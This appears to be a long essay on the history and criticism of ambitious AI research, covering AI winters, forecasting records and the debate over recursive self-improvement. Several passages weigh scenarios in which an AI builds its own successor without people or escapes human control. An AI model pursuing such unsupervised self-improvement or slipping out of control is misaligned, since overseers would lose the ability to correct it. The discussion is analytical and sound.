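Britain's Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion of AI. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. In the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973), he sorted AI into three kinds of work. He saw a clear purpose in two of them, automating particular jobs and using computers to model the nervous system. He placed the third between them and called it building robots, meaning devices that imitate a range of human abilities without doing anything useful.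 He thought this work had made the most disappointing progress, and he doubted the reasons for doing it at all.

That middle category included most research on general intelligence. After the report came out, the British government ended its support for AI research at all but two universities, and the academic establishment took almost a decade to regain confidence in the field.

Researchers responded by setting less ambitious goals. Nils Nilsson, who had led work on the Stanford robot, later wrote that sometime in the 1970s the field turned from general problem-solving systems to expert programs. By 1986 one of these programs, which configured computer orders, was saving its owner about $40 million a year. Expert programs sold well, and the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, but then most of that market collapsed as well.

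Obsolete's *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"*, an extract from a book on the AI industry, blames the audacity of the Dartmouth founders for starting a cycle of hype and disappointment that has never stopped. The second collapse doesn't fit this account well. Investors in the 1980s mostly wanted narrow commercial programs, and AI researchers warned them against expecting too much. At a 1984 panel, Drew McDermott urged his colleagues to prevent an "AI winter" by disciplining themselves and educating the public. Some projects were ambitious, such as Cyc and Japan's ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, but most of the money lost had gone into modest ones. Both times, the damage came from promising results too soon, which people can do with modest projects as easily as with ambitious ones.

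The losses of the 1970s were also uneven. Nilsson remembered 1975 to 1985 as a boom because the promise of applications kept total funding up, although basic research suffered.

### Lisp, time-sharing and a lost bet

McCarthy answered Lighthill in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*. He complained that Lighthill's categories left out the field's main scientific aim, to study how problem-solving works whether a brain or a machine does it. He also listed ways AI research had been useful outside the field. The programming language Lisp, which he had designed for AI, had found uses in physics, and other languages had copied some of its features. The first proposals for time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, came partly from people who wanted it for AI. AI laboratories had also developed picture-processing methods that others adopted.

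These are substantial gains, and time-sharing alone probably repaid the cost of early AI research many times over. But McCarthy conceded that such tools were peripheral to the main problems of AI and that people might have developed them without AI in mind, though they didn't. Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements, was a better example because he thought it had always belonged to AI proper. However, it was an expert program for one narrow subject.

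McCarthy was also frank about his own side. He wrote that every so often somebody invented a general scheme of intelligence and published predictions based on it, and the scheme turned out to be wrong. He expected one of these schemes to succeed eventually but wished their inventors would express their hopes more guardedly. He also mentioned that he would lose £250 if chess programs played no better than experienced amateurs by 1978, and he later lost the money.

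Ambitious AI laboratories were very productive, and their by-products included Lisp and time-sharing. Their ambition may not explain this, because they also had the best computers and many of the cleverest programmers of the time. Lisp and time-sharing also didn't bring anyone noticeably closer to a machine with general intelligence.

### How general intelligence became a respectable goal again

Some of the founders disliked the retreat. In *Eye on the Prize* (1995), Nilsson urged AI researchers to return to building general systems. Ten years later, in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, he proposed measuring progress by the share of ordinary paid jobs that a machine could learn to do. He advised starting with a system that had limited built-in abilities and could improve by learning, similar to the weak mind Yudkowsky wanted to start with. Minsky was harsher, saying in a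 2003 talk that AI had been brain-dead since the 1970s and complaining that graduate students were wasting years soldering little robots. He made an exception for Lenat, because Cyc at least attempted something large.

A small group of researchers began to call the original goal "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, to distinguish it from what most of the field was doing. They have held an annual conference since 2008 and started a journal in 2009.

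In 2018 Brooks counted 47 papers in the journal's whole history and about 20 a year at the conference, and he found nothing in them close to engineering. He also examined a Bay Area institute he didn't name, evidently MIRI, where Yudkowsky works. Of its 93 publications and talks since 2001, he classed 36 as predictions of when AGI would arrive, and he said nobody had used any of the rest in an application. He thought the new name misled journalists into believing that work on general intelligence had only just begun, when thousands of researchers had been working on it for 62 years.

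The count is a fair criticism of the AGI community as a source of working technology, but it leaves out what people who passed through that community did next. Shane Legg, who helped to popularize the term AGI, founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and they described their aim as solving intelligence. They approached Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, around the time of a conference organized by Yudkowsky's institute. In 2015, the founders of OpenAI announced that they wanted to advance "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's 2018 charter named AGI as the goal and defined it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

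An ambitious goal can attract people whom a narrower one would not. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews recalls three acquaintances who staked their careers on AI mattering enormously, one of whom later co-founded Anthropic. Matthews thought this was a poor bet at the time and now admits being wrong. However, we hear more about people whose bets paid off than about those whose bets failed, such as the people who spent the 1980s on Japan's effort to build intelligent computers.

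### Chips, data and benchmarks

The rival explanation is that AI advanced when computers became fast enough and data plentiful enough, regardless of how ambitious its researchers' goals were. On this view, researchers made progress mostly by competing on narrow benchmarks, which are shared tests scored so that everyone can see which method works best.

The standard example is ImageNet, a photograph-labeling contest. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto entered a neural network trained on 1.2 million labeled photographs. With five guesses per picture, the network was wrong about 15% of the time, against 26% for the runner-up. It ran on two graphics cards made for video games. Brooks points out that the basic learning method dated from the 1980s, when networks had two or three layers instead of a dozen. The later networks needed some clever changes, but above all they needed thirty years of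 improvement in computer chips. In 1984 Minsky and Roger Schank, another AI pioneer, had made the same complaint about expert systems, which they thought used twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computing had made practical.

Much of what language models depend on also came from people with other aims. Gamers paid for the development of the chips the models run on. Millions of people wrote the web text the models learn from for their own reasons. A team at Google created the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and in 2017 tested it mainly on translation from English into German and French.

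This account explains the timing much better than ambition does. Brooks says that general intelligence was always the ultimate goal of AI researchers, even when their daily work was narrow. If that is right, the goal was much the same in 1975 as in 2012, so it can't explain why progress suddenly sped up.

It is a weaker explanation of who built the first general systems. In 2018 Google had the transformer, far more computers than OpenAI and an enormous amount of text. It trained language models too, but used them mostly to improve products it already had. A company that wants better translation or search has little reason to spend millions of dollars on a program that only continues whatever text it is given. OpenAI had one because its researchers suspected that such a program would pick up general abilities as it grew. They trained larger and larger models, and by 2020 GPT-3 could translate,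 answer questions and write simple programs without separate training for each task. Other companies then copied the approach. Ambition probably sped things up here, perhaps by a few years, though Google might soon have got there by itself.

Cyc and Japan's ten-year plan were ambitious and well funded but lacked the chips and data that later proved necessary, and neither led to general intelligence. Speech recognition and machine translation had narrower goals and a steady supply of data. Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, said in 2014 that both had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years. In these cases, grand aims were not necessary for success and achieved little without adequate chips and data. But these are only a handful of cases, and they differ in many other ways.

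Better evidence would have to come from records made before anyone knew the outcome. Historians could sample many projects from grant applications and company founding documents, note which ones aimed at general intelligence, and count how many of each kind produced a method that others later relied on. They would have to include the failures, which are harder to find. They could also compare laboratories that had similar computers and data but different goals, as OpenAI and parts of Google did around 2018. If the laboratories with narrow goals reached general systems at about the same time, ambition made little difference.

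The effect of ambition on AI progress is now hard to separate from that of computing power, even when the contribution of ideas can be estimated. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Growth in computing power contributed even more. But by the end of that period, ambition was one cause of that growth, because companies were buying many of the chips in the hope of building AGI.

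### Always about twenty years away

Ambition may have helped the field, but it also made its forecasts unreliable. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. This pattern was just as common among experts as among non-experts, and just as common among forecasts that had already failed. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' forecasts and 27 for non-experts', so experts agreed with one another about as little as non-experts did.

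Psychologists who study expert judgment would expect this. People get good at prediction by making many similar predictions and quickly learning how each turned out, but forecasters of human-level AI get no such feedback. Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish between problems that steady work can solve and those that need a new insight. It is much harder to predict when the second kind will be solved. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved when they wrote.

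Muehlhauser noticed a weakness in the collection. About 70% of the individual forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists in the 1990s, or one person's series of interviews. The people who collected the forecasts belonged to the same circles. They found only three forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, so the joke that AI is always twenty years away is a better description of a few prolific forecasting groups than of the field as a whole.

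### Hanson's survey of progress

Robin Hanson tried to avoid asking people to guess a date. In August 2012, Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, asked researchers who had spent about twenty years in one branch of AI how far it had come in that time, as a share of the distance to human ability. His own answer was 5 to 10%, with no sign of acceleration, and several colleagues agreed. If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in twenty years and keeps to the same pace, the whole journey takes

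20 / f years.

At a rate of 5% every twenty years, reaching human-level AI would take 400 years in total, or 200 years if the rate were 10%. Twenty of those years have already passed. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and maybe many centuries.

He kept asking people until 2017, and their answers varied more than you would expect from the headline. Melanie Mitchell gave 5% for reasoning by analogy, Claire Cardie gave 20% for language, and Aaron Dollar gave less than 1% for robots that grasp things. Boi Faltings said that programs had surpassed people at one kind of logical puzzle twenty years earlier.

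AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* compared these answers with a larger survey from 2016. The answers from Hanson's fifteen or so experts implied a median wait of 372 years from 2020 for human-level AI, while the 107 usable answers in the larger survey implied 36 years. Much of the difference came from experience. In the larger survey, the answers of the eight people who had worked in their branch for at least twenty years implied 142 years, while those of people with less than ten years implied 24. The newcomers may have been naive, but progress may also have sped up recently, as 67% of those in the larger survey said it had. In that case, the veterans were averaging in many slow years.

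The extrapolation has failed badly for language. Cardie's figure implied that programs would need about eighty years from 2013, but language models had matched ordinary people on most written tests within about twelve. Hanson's method assumed a constant pace, and he published his post only weeks before the ImageNet result. The method also assumed that each branch of AI would progress separately, but large neural networks then advanced translation, question answering and programming together. The robotics answers have held up better, since household robots still can't do most of what people do with their hands.

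If progress compounds, even a correct estimate of how far a field has come is little help in predicting how long the rest will take. If the share covered doubles every five years, a field that has come 5% of the way needs only about 22 more years, since it takes fewer than five doublings to get from 5% to 100%. At a constant pace of 5% every 20 years, it would need 380. Hanson's experts may therefore have judged the distance quite well and still have been wrong about the date by centuries.

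### Forecasts that were too low

Recent forecasts, by contrast, have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on political events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts were also too cautious, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

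Todd's own forecasts were among the bolder ones, but they were still too low. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many people thought wildly aggressive, was one of the more accurate forecasts. By Todd's account, events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as it described.

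Scoring end-of-2026 forecasts in October finds a larger share of underestimates than scoring them the following January would. If AI passes a predicted value in April, the forecast is already too low, but nobody can call a forecast too high until the year is over. For example, Todd's prediction that leading AI companies would be earning $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may yet turn out too high.

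Other reviews found smaller errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were twenty points too low on a test of hacking skills but fairly close on most of the other tests. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisited a 2016 survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged that after six years the predictions looked about right overall. The large underestimates seem to be from the past two years, when progress was faster than before.

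Forecasters have made worse errors by being too optimistic about what AI would do to jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three researchers behind the ImageNet result, said that radiologists would no longer be needed to read scans within five years. Ten years later, the number of radiologists is still expected to grow. Hinton gave two reasons for his error in a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026). Cheaper readings had led hospitals to do more scans, and he had based his idea of the job on a former student who disliked people and only interpreted images. Anyone who judges AI research by its programming tasks could make the same mistake when predicting how soon machines will take it over.

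## What does the charge of hubris add to the argument?

Each side of this debate has often blamed the other's mistakes on character flaws. Critics call the people who plan a seed AI arrogant, and defenders answer that it is arrogant to think nothing could equal human intelligence. These accusations are rarely evidence about whether seed AI is feasible, though some come with relevant arguments.

People who call the plan hubris may mean any of three things:

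- Its proponents think too highly of themselves.
- AI researchers have promised too much so often that their latest promises deserve little trust.
- Nobody should try to build a mind superior to the human one, even if it can be done.

The complaint about past promises is relevant to whether seed AI is feasible, because people whose forecasts failed before may well be wrong again. The proponents' arrogance would matter only if others had to take their claims on trust. Good and Yudkowsky published their arguments, so anyone can check them, whether or not either man was arrogant. The moral objection doesn't affect whether seed AI is feasible, and it worries people most when they think the attempt might succeed.

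### Fifty years of promises

Peter Kassan's *A.I. Gone Awry*, published in the magazine *Skeptic* in 2006, finds "hubris, and naïveté" in the 1955 Dartmouth proposal and in AI research ever since. Kassan wrote that after half a century the field had "nothing but promises and failures", and that its goal kept receding like a mirage. He quoted R. V. Guha, who had left Cyc in 1994, as saying that the team was killing itself "trying to create a pale shadow of what had been promised".

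Kassan also gave technical reasons for expecting more failure. After forty years of studying a worm with about 300 nerve cells, scientists still had no working computer model of its nervous system. The human cortex has 100 million times as many cells. Kassan estimated that a program to simulate it would be about 25 million times as long as Microsoft Windows, even with one line of code per connection, and he put the chance of finishing such a project at "effectively zero". He also argued that no program could tell who "they" are in "The committee denied the group a parade permit because they feared violence" without a special store of knowledge about committees and marches.

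Language models could interpret most sentences of this kind by 2019, even though nobody had built such a store for them. The argument about length wrongly assumed that people would have to write the code for every connection. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion adjustable connections, and a fairly short training program set them all. It did not simulate a brain, so the difficulty of simulating one turned out to matter much less than Kassan thought.

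Kassan makes a more interesting comparison with flight, which had produced jets, helicopters and airlines within fifty years of the Wright brothers' first flight, while AI had nothing similar to show after fifty years. But he counts flight's fifty years from its first success and AI's from its first grant application. Inventors had been trying to build flying machines for about a century before 1903, so a critic in 1900 could have made much the same argument against flight.

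One can estimate roughly how much a record of failure should count with Laplace's rule, which Yudkowsky applied to coin tosses. If people have failed to reach a goal for N years, and one knows nothing else about it, the chance that they will fail for another k years is

(N + 1) / (N + k + 1).

After fifty years of failure, the chance of twenty more is 51/71, or about 72%, which leaves a 28% chance of success by 2026. The rule is crude because it treats all years alike, although computers were getting much faster. It also implies a 50% chance of success in the first year, which is far too high for human-level AI, so a more sensible starting assumption would give less than 28%. Even so, fifty years of failure justified doubt in 2006, but not calling the goal a mirage.

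Kassan's arguments would be just as strong without the word "hubris". He was right that researchers had promised too much, and he could show it by comparing their forecasts with the results. Many sceptics now fail the same test because their recent forecasts have been too low.

### How extraordinary is the claim?

Another common reply to talk of runaway AI is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) applies this to three predictions that often go together: that AI will do most of the work of improving AI within a few years, that it will then quickly surpass the best people at almost every mental task, and that it will transform the world soon afterward. Since this would be the largest and fastest change in human history, Williams thinks people should start out doubtful.

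Bayes' rule says how evidence should change such a doubt:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

Williams mentions a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. Suppose somebody had given the three predictions a 1% chance, and thought a gold medal 50% likely if they were true and 2.3% likely if they were false. The medal would multiply the odds by about 22, raising the 1% to about 18%. It would take a few independent surprises of this size to make the predictions probable.

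However, recent surprises are not fully independent. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, attributes many of the gains in mathematics and programming to one training method, which rewards a model for answers that a computer can check. If so, successes in those two fields are weaker evidence about progress in other fields than they seem.

The maxim also applies to some parts of the seed AI proposal more than others. The claim that a program can improve a small part of itself isn't extraordinary, since Eurisko occasionally did so in the early 1980s. The claim that improvement will keep accelerating is much bolder. Thorstad's arguments about growth are a serious attempt to explain why that claim is initially improbable.

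Williams points out that the believers include AI pioneers and people with good forecasting records, and he does not dismiss them as frauds. He calls his own view "responsible AI scepticism", which accepts that AI is improving rapidly but expects its effects to be slower and more uneven. He thinks the best sceptical arguments are about the speed and scale of change, not its direction. None of them is conclusive, so he thinks societies should prepare in case the believers are right.

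### A form of religion?

In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski called belief in superintelligence "a form of religion" and agreed with people who call it the "nerd Apocalypse". Bjarnason (2023), also titled *Superintelligence*, repeated the passage and called it "still accurate". Joi Ito, then director of MIT's Media Lab, also compared the singularity, an expected moment when AI leaves people behind, to a religion. In an essay quoted in *The notion of singularity ... is a religion* (2019), he attributed it mostly to people who had used computers to solve problems that once seemed impossibly complex.

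Scholars have made the comparison with less hostility. Cole-Turner, in *The Singularity and the Rapture*, compares the hopes of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, with those of popular evangelical writers such as Hal Lindsey. Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI, treats the singularity as an object of belief. At least one person, the self-driving-car engineer Anthony Levandowski, has founded an actual church. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* reports that he closed it in 2021 and announced its revival in 2023, when he said a couple of thousand people were joining him.

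The resemblance to religion is real in some cases, but people can hold a belief for religious reasons and still be right. The comparison is evidence only if it helps predict how believers reason. People who hold a belief for comfort tend to keep it when their predictions fail, perhaps by moving the date. Yudkowsky's record doesn't fit this pattern neatly. In 2002, after his early hopes for 2005 or 2010, he admitted that he had no idea where open-ended improvement would begin or how fast it would go. But by 2008 he was arguing against Hanson that AI could improve very fast.

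Cegłowski and Ito also make testable points. Ito warns against mistaking an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, for endless growth. Cegłowski doubts that a mind could redesign itself and move into the new version without relearning everything at human speed. He was partly right, because AI companies usually have to train a new model from scratch. But this takes months rather than the twenty years it takes to raise a person.

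Defenders have often answered in the same style. *Will the "Geek Rapture" Nonsense Ever Stop?* suggests that science fiction writers attack the singularity because it outshines their stories. A piece from the Oxford Martin School quotes the transhumanist Simon Young, who accuses religious opponents of "blind faith in the absence of evidence". Scott Alexander gave a more useful reply when the writer Ted Chiang traced fears of AI to the psychology of Silicon Valley. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Alexander pointed out that the fears began with an Oxford philosopher and Yudkowsky, who he thought was living in Chicago at the time, and that the technology industry took them up later.

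In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) collects dozens of insults that sceptics have used, including "crypto-religious" and "megalomaniacal". He complains about the insults but likens the sceptics to climate change deniers and attributes their doubts to ignorance, financial interest or fear of losing their sense of worth. He also defines denial as doubt that contradicts a scientific consensus about AI risk. Yet when sceptics point out that most AI researchers aren't worried, he replies that "you don't get to vote on reality or truth". Each position is reasonable on its own, but he can't appeal to consensus only when it favors him.

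### Taboo and chauvinism

Yudkowsky's complaints about his opponents were more specific. In 2002 he said that AI researchers had made human-level machines a taboo subject because they were embarrassed by earlier claims. Even the few who still discussed general intelligence, he said, wanted to achieve it before talking about the human level, and to forget about anything higher. If he was right, nobody could take the field's silence as a considered judgment that such machines were impossible.

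This carried less weight after 2009, when a panel of the main American AI society reviewed the idea of an intelligence explosion and said it was skeptical. Defenders of the idea then had to answer a stated opinion, even if embarrassment had helped to form it.

Yudkowsky's narrower charge of "biological chauvinism" applied only to people who think that an AI of human ability could never improve its own code. He compared AI researchers with evolutionary psychologists, who learn not to regard *Homo sapiens* as the goal of evolution. He argued that being the first species clever enough to develop a fast-growing culture is no reason to think humans are near the upper limit of intelligence. On this view, the greater arrogance is to suppose that human thought cannot be copied.

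Some critics do suppose this. In *AI and the Singularity*, Logan and Braga (2020) reject the idea that computers will ever be smarter than their makers, because human intelligence also includes curiosity, imagination, wisdom, humor and more than a dozen other traits that they consider unique to people. As evidence, they cite a gravitational-wave signal from two merging neutron stars, which automatic software at one American detector discarded because of a glitch. A physicist, Reed Essick, found the signal by going through the data by hand. Logan and Braga conclude that AI by itself "will never entirely replace human intelligence".

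In the incident, one program made a mistake and a careful person corrected it, but a single case can't establish what future programs will never do. The list of traits isn't enough either, because Logan and Braga would also need to explain why a machine couldn't have them, or why it would need all of them to improve an AI. Joy, for example, may be unique to living things without helping to find a better training method.

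Even if the critics are vain, that doesn't make them wrong. The charge of chauvinism also doesn't fit a critic like Brooks, who thinks people can probably build human-level AI but will need a century or more. A person can believe humans are nothing special and still expect engineers to find a brain very hard to match.

### Who gains from doubt, and who from alarm

In a 2018 paper that Logan and Braga collected, Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, asked whether people might spread doubt about superintelligence for political reasons. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims at better understanding, from politicized scepticism, which has some other purpose. His main example was the tobacco industry, which tried to delay regulation by persuading people that the link between smoking and cancer was still uncertain.

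Baum found only hints of anything similar in AI. Some academics seemed to play down superintelligence to protect their field's reputation, since exaggerated promises had cost it funding before. A few technology executives dismissed the risk, and their companies stood to lose from regulation. But most of the debate was civil, and only two of the 45 projects in a survey of work on general AI dismissed concerns about the risks.

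He thought a campaign of doubt could be unusually effective if one began. The experts on AI often work for the companies that regulation would affect, whereas tobacco farmers were never the experts on cancer. Some of these companies also control what billions of people read online. Nobody can settle the question by testing a superintelligence, because none exists yet.

Baum took no position on whether the sceptics were right, and his analysis gives no reason to think them wrong. Someone with a financial motive can still have a good argument, but the motive is a reason to check claims that outsiders cannot easily verify, such as a company's private test results.

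Baum mentioned that companies might express concern instead, to appear responsible, and by 2026 this was the more common pattern. Alarm about powerful AI can also be good advertising for it. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that stories about superintelligence "perform very intentional political work". When Anthropic called in June 2026 for the world to have the option of slowing AI development, Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* noted that any market leader would like its competitors to stop catching up, but judged that Anthropic's leaders seemed sincere. Salvaggio published his criticism as Anthropic prepared to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion.

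### From seed AI to recursive self-improvement

The word "hubris" suited seed AI because seed AI was a plan, and people can judge a plan too ambitious before anyone carries it out. The term "seed AI" has since largely gone out of use. A 2006 biographical note on Yudkowsky still gave "seed AI" and "recursive self-improvement" as two names for one idea, but by 2026 companies, newspapers and critics mostly used the second, often shortened to RSI.

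In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain points out that each AI in such a series might also revise what counts as "better", so later ones could be very different from the first.

A seed AI is a kind of machine, while recursive self-improvement is a process that can happen to varying degrees. The Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that some companies use the term for any contribution AI makes to improving models, and others only for a fully autonomous process. The computer scientist John Thickstun says that, in the broad sense, it has been going on for years, because researchers use existing models to write code for new ones. Anthropic defines it narrowly, as an AI that can design and develop its own successor "fully autonomously". Two people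 who agree on all the facts can therefore still disagree about whether the process has begun.

Dean Ball clears up much of this confusion by distinguishing weak recursion, in which AI helps people build better AI, from strong recursion, in which a technology plans and develops its successor alone. Ball thinks no technology has ever achieved strong recursion. He accepted METR's findings about Anthropic as good evidence of weak recursion but saw almost no evidence of the strong kind. He fears that people who confuse the two will restrict the ordinary use of AI in research. Ball works for OpenAI, which such restrictions would hurt, but readers can check the distinction for themselves.

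Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. A group of AI agents usually consists of many copies of one model, so he expects them to converge on the same ideas if nobody redirects them, much as a microphone too close to its speaker produces only a howl. He describes an experiment in which agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers and the people who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents could set up experiments, but they kept following approaches that had clearly failed. He also quotes a technical paper's remark that every self-improvement loop rests on the assumption that "some signal can substitute for human judgment". Critics can therefore ask at each step what replaces the person and how well it works.

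The journalist Eoin Higgins (2026), in *Hyster-AI*, relies much more on description. He calls the fear of recursive self-improvement a panic and uses "doomers" for people who worry about AI "past the point of rational fear". By this definition all doomers are irrational, so calling somebody a doomer assumes what Higgins needs to show. He does concede that recursive self-improvement sounds concerning "on the face of it".

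### Too weak or too dangerous

Critics used to accuse AI researchers mainly of overpromising, but many now accuse AI companies of recklessness. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, told the Los Angeles Times that automating AI research was probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity". He says this because he thinks the companies are getting close to doing it.

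In their strong forms, these charges contradict each other. If self-improving AI can't be built, a company that pursues it will waste money but won't lose control of a superintelligence. Milder versions are compatible, because a company might overstate its chances and still be taking too great a risk. A company with a 5% chance of creating an uncontrollable machine would probably fail to create one, but no regulator would accept a 5% chance of disaster at a nuclear power station.

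The computer scientist Stuart Russell mocked people who rely on failure to keep everyone safe. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Russell compares them to a bus driver who heads for a cliff as fast as possible and assures the passengers that the bus will run out of gas first.

The moral objection doesn't depend on a forecast that AI will succeed soon. Yudkowsky granted this in 2002, when he wrote that critics may already ask AI researchers why they think their goal is desirable, whether it is five years away or fifty. He answered that civilization would benefit greatly from intelligence above the human level and might not survive without it. He still thinks people can build such a machine, but he has since become one of the best-known opponents of doing so.

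### Turning the charge into a claim

Consider the sentence "It is hubris to think that a few decades of AI research can produce a machine that improves itself." No event could prove it wrong, because even a successful project can be arrogant. A critic who wants to say something about feasibility could rewrite it in four steps:

1. Leave out the people. The claim becomes "AI research will not soon produce a machine that improves itself."
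2. Replace "soon" with a date. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI will be able to create its own successor with no human involvement, so the critic could use the same date.
3. Define "itself". People may provide the computers and electricity, but they may not choose the experiments, correct the code or judge the results.
4. Define "improves". The new model must beat the old one on tests that independent examiners write after its training ends.

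The resulting prediction is that by the end of 2028, no AI will be able to build a successor that beats it on new tests unless people choose the experiments, correct the code or judge the results. To test this, the companies would have to let an AI try to do the work alone, since one might already be capable of it but never have been given the chance.

The critic should also give a probability. Clark's forecast leaves a 40% chance of failure, so it isn't the kind of firm timetable that Zittrain says makes someone seem "deluded or selling something". Suppose the critic puts the chance of success at 5%. A standard way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better.

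| Outcome by the end of 2028 | Clark's score (60%) | The critic's score (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| An AI passes the trial | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| No AI passes | 0.36 | 0.0025 |

One result would not show who forecasts better, but the results of a series of such claims could. The rewritten sentence also covers only one round of improvement. A critic who doubts runaway improvement needs a separate claim, for example that the successor will not be able to build a third model with at least as large a gain.
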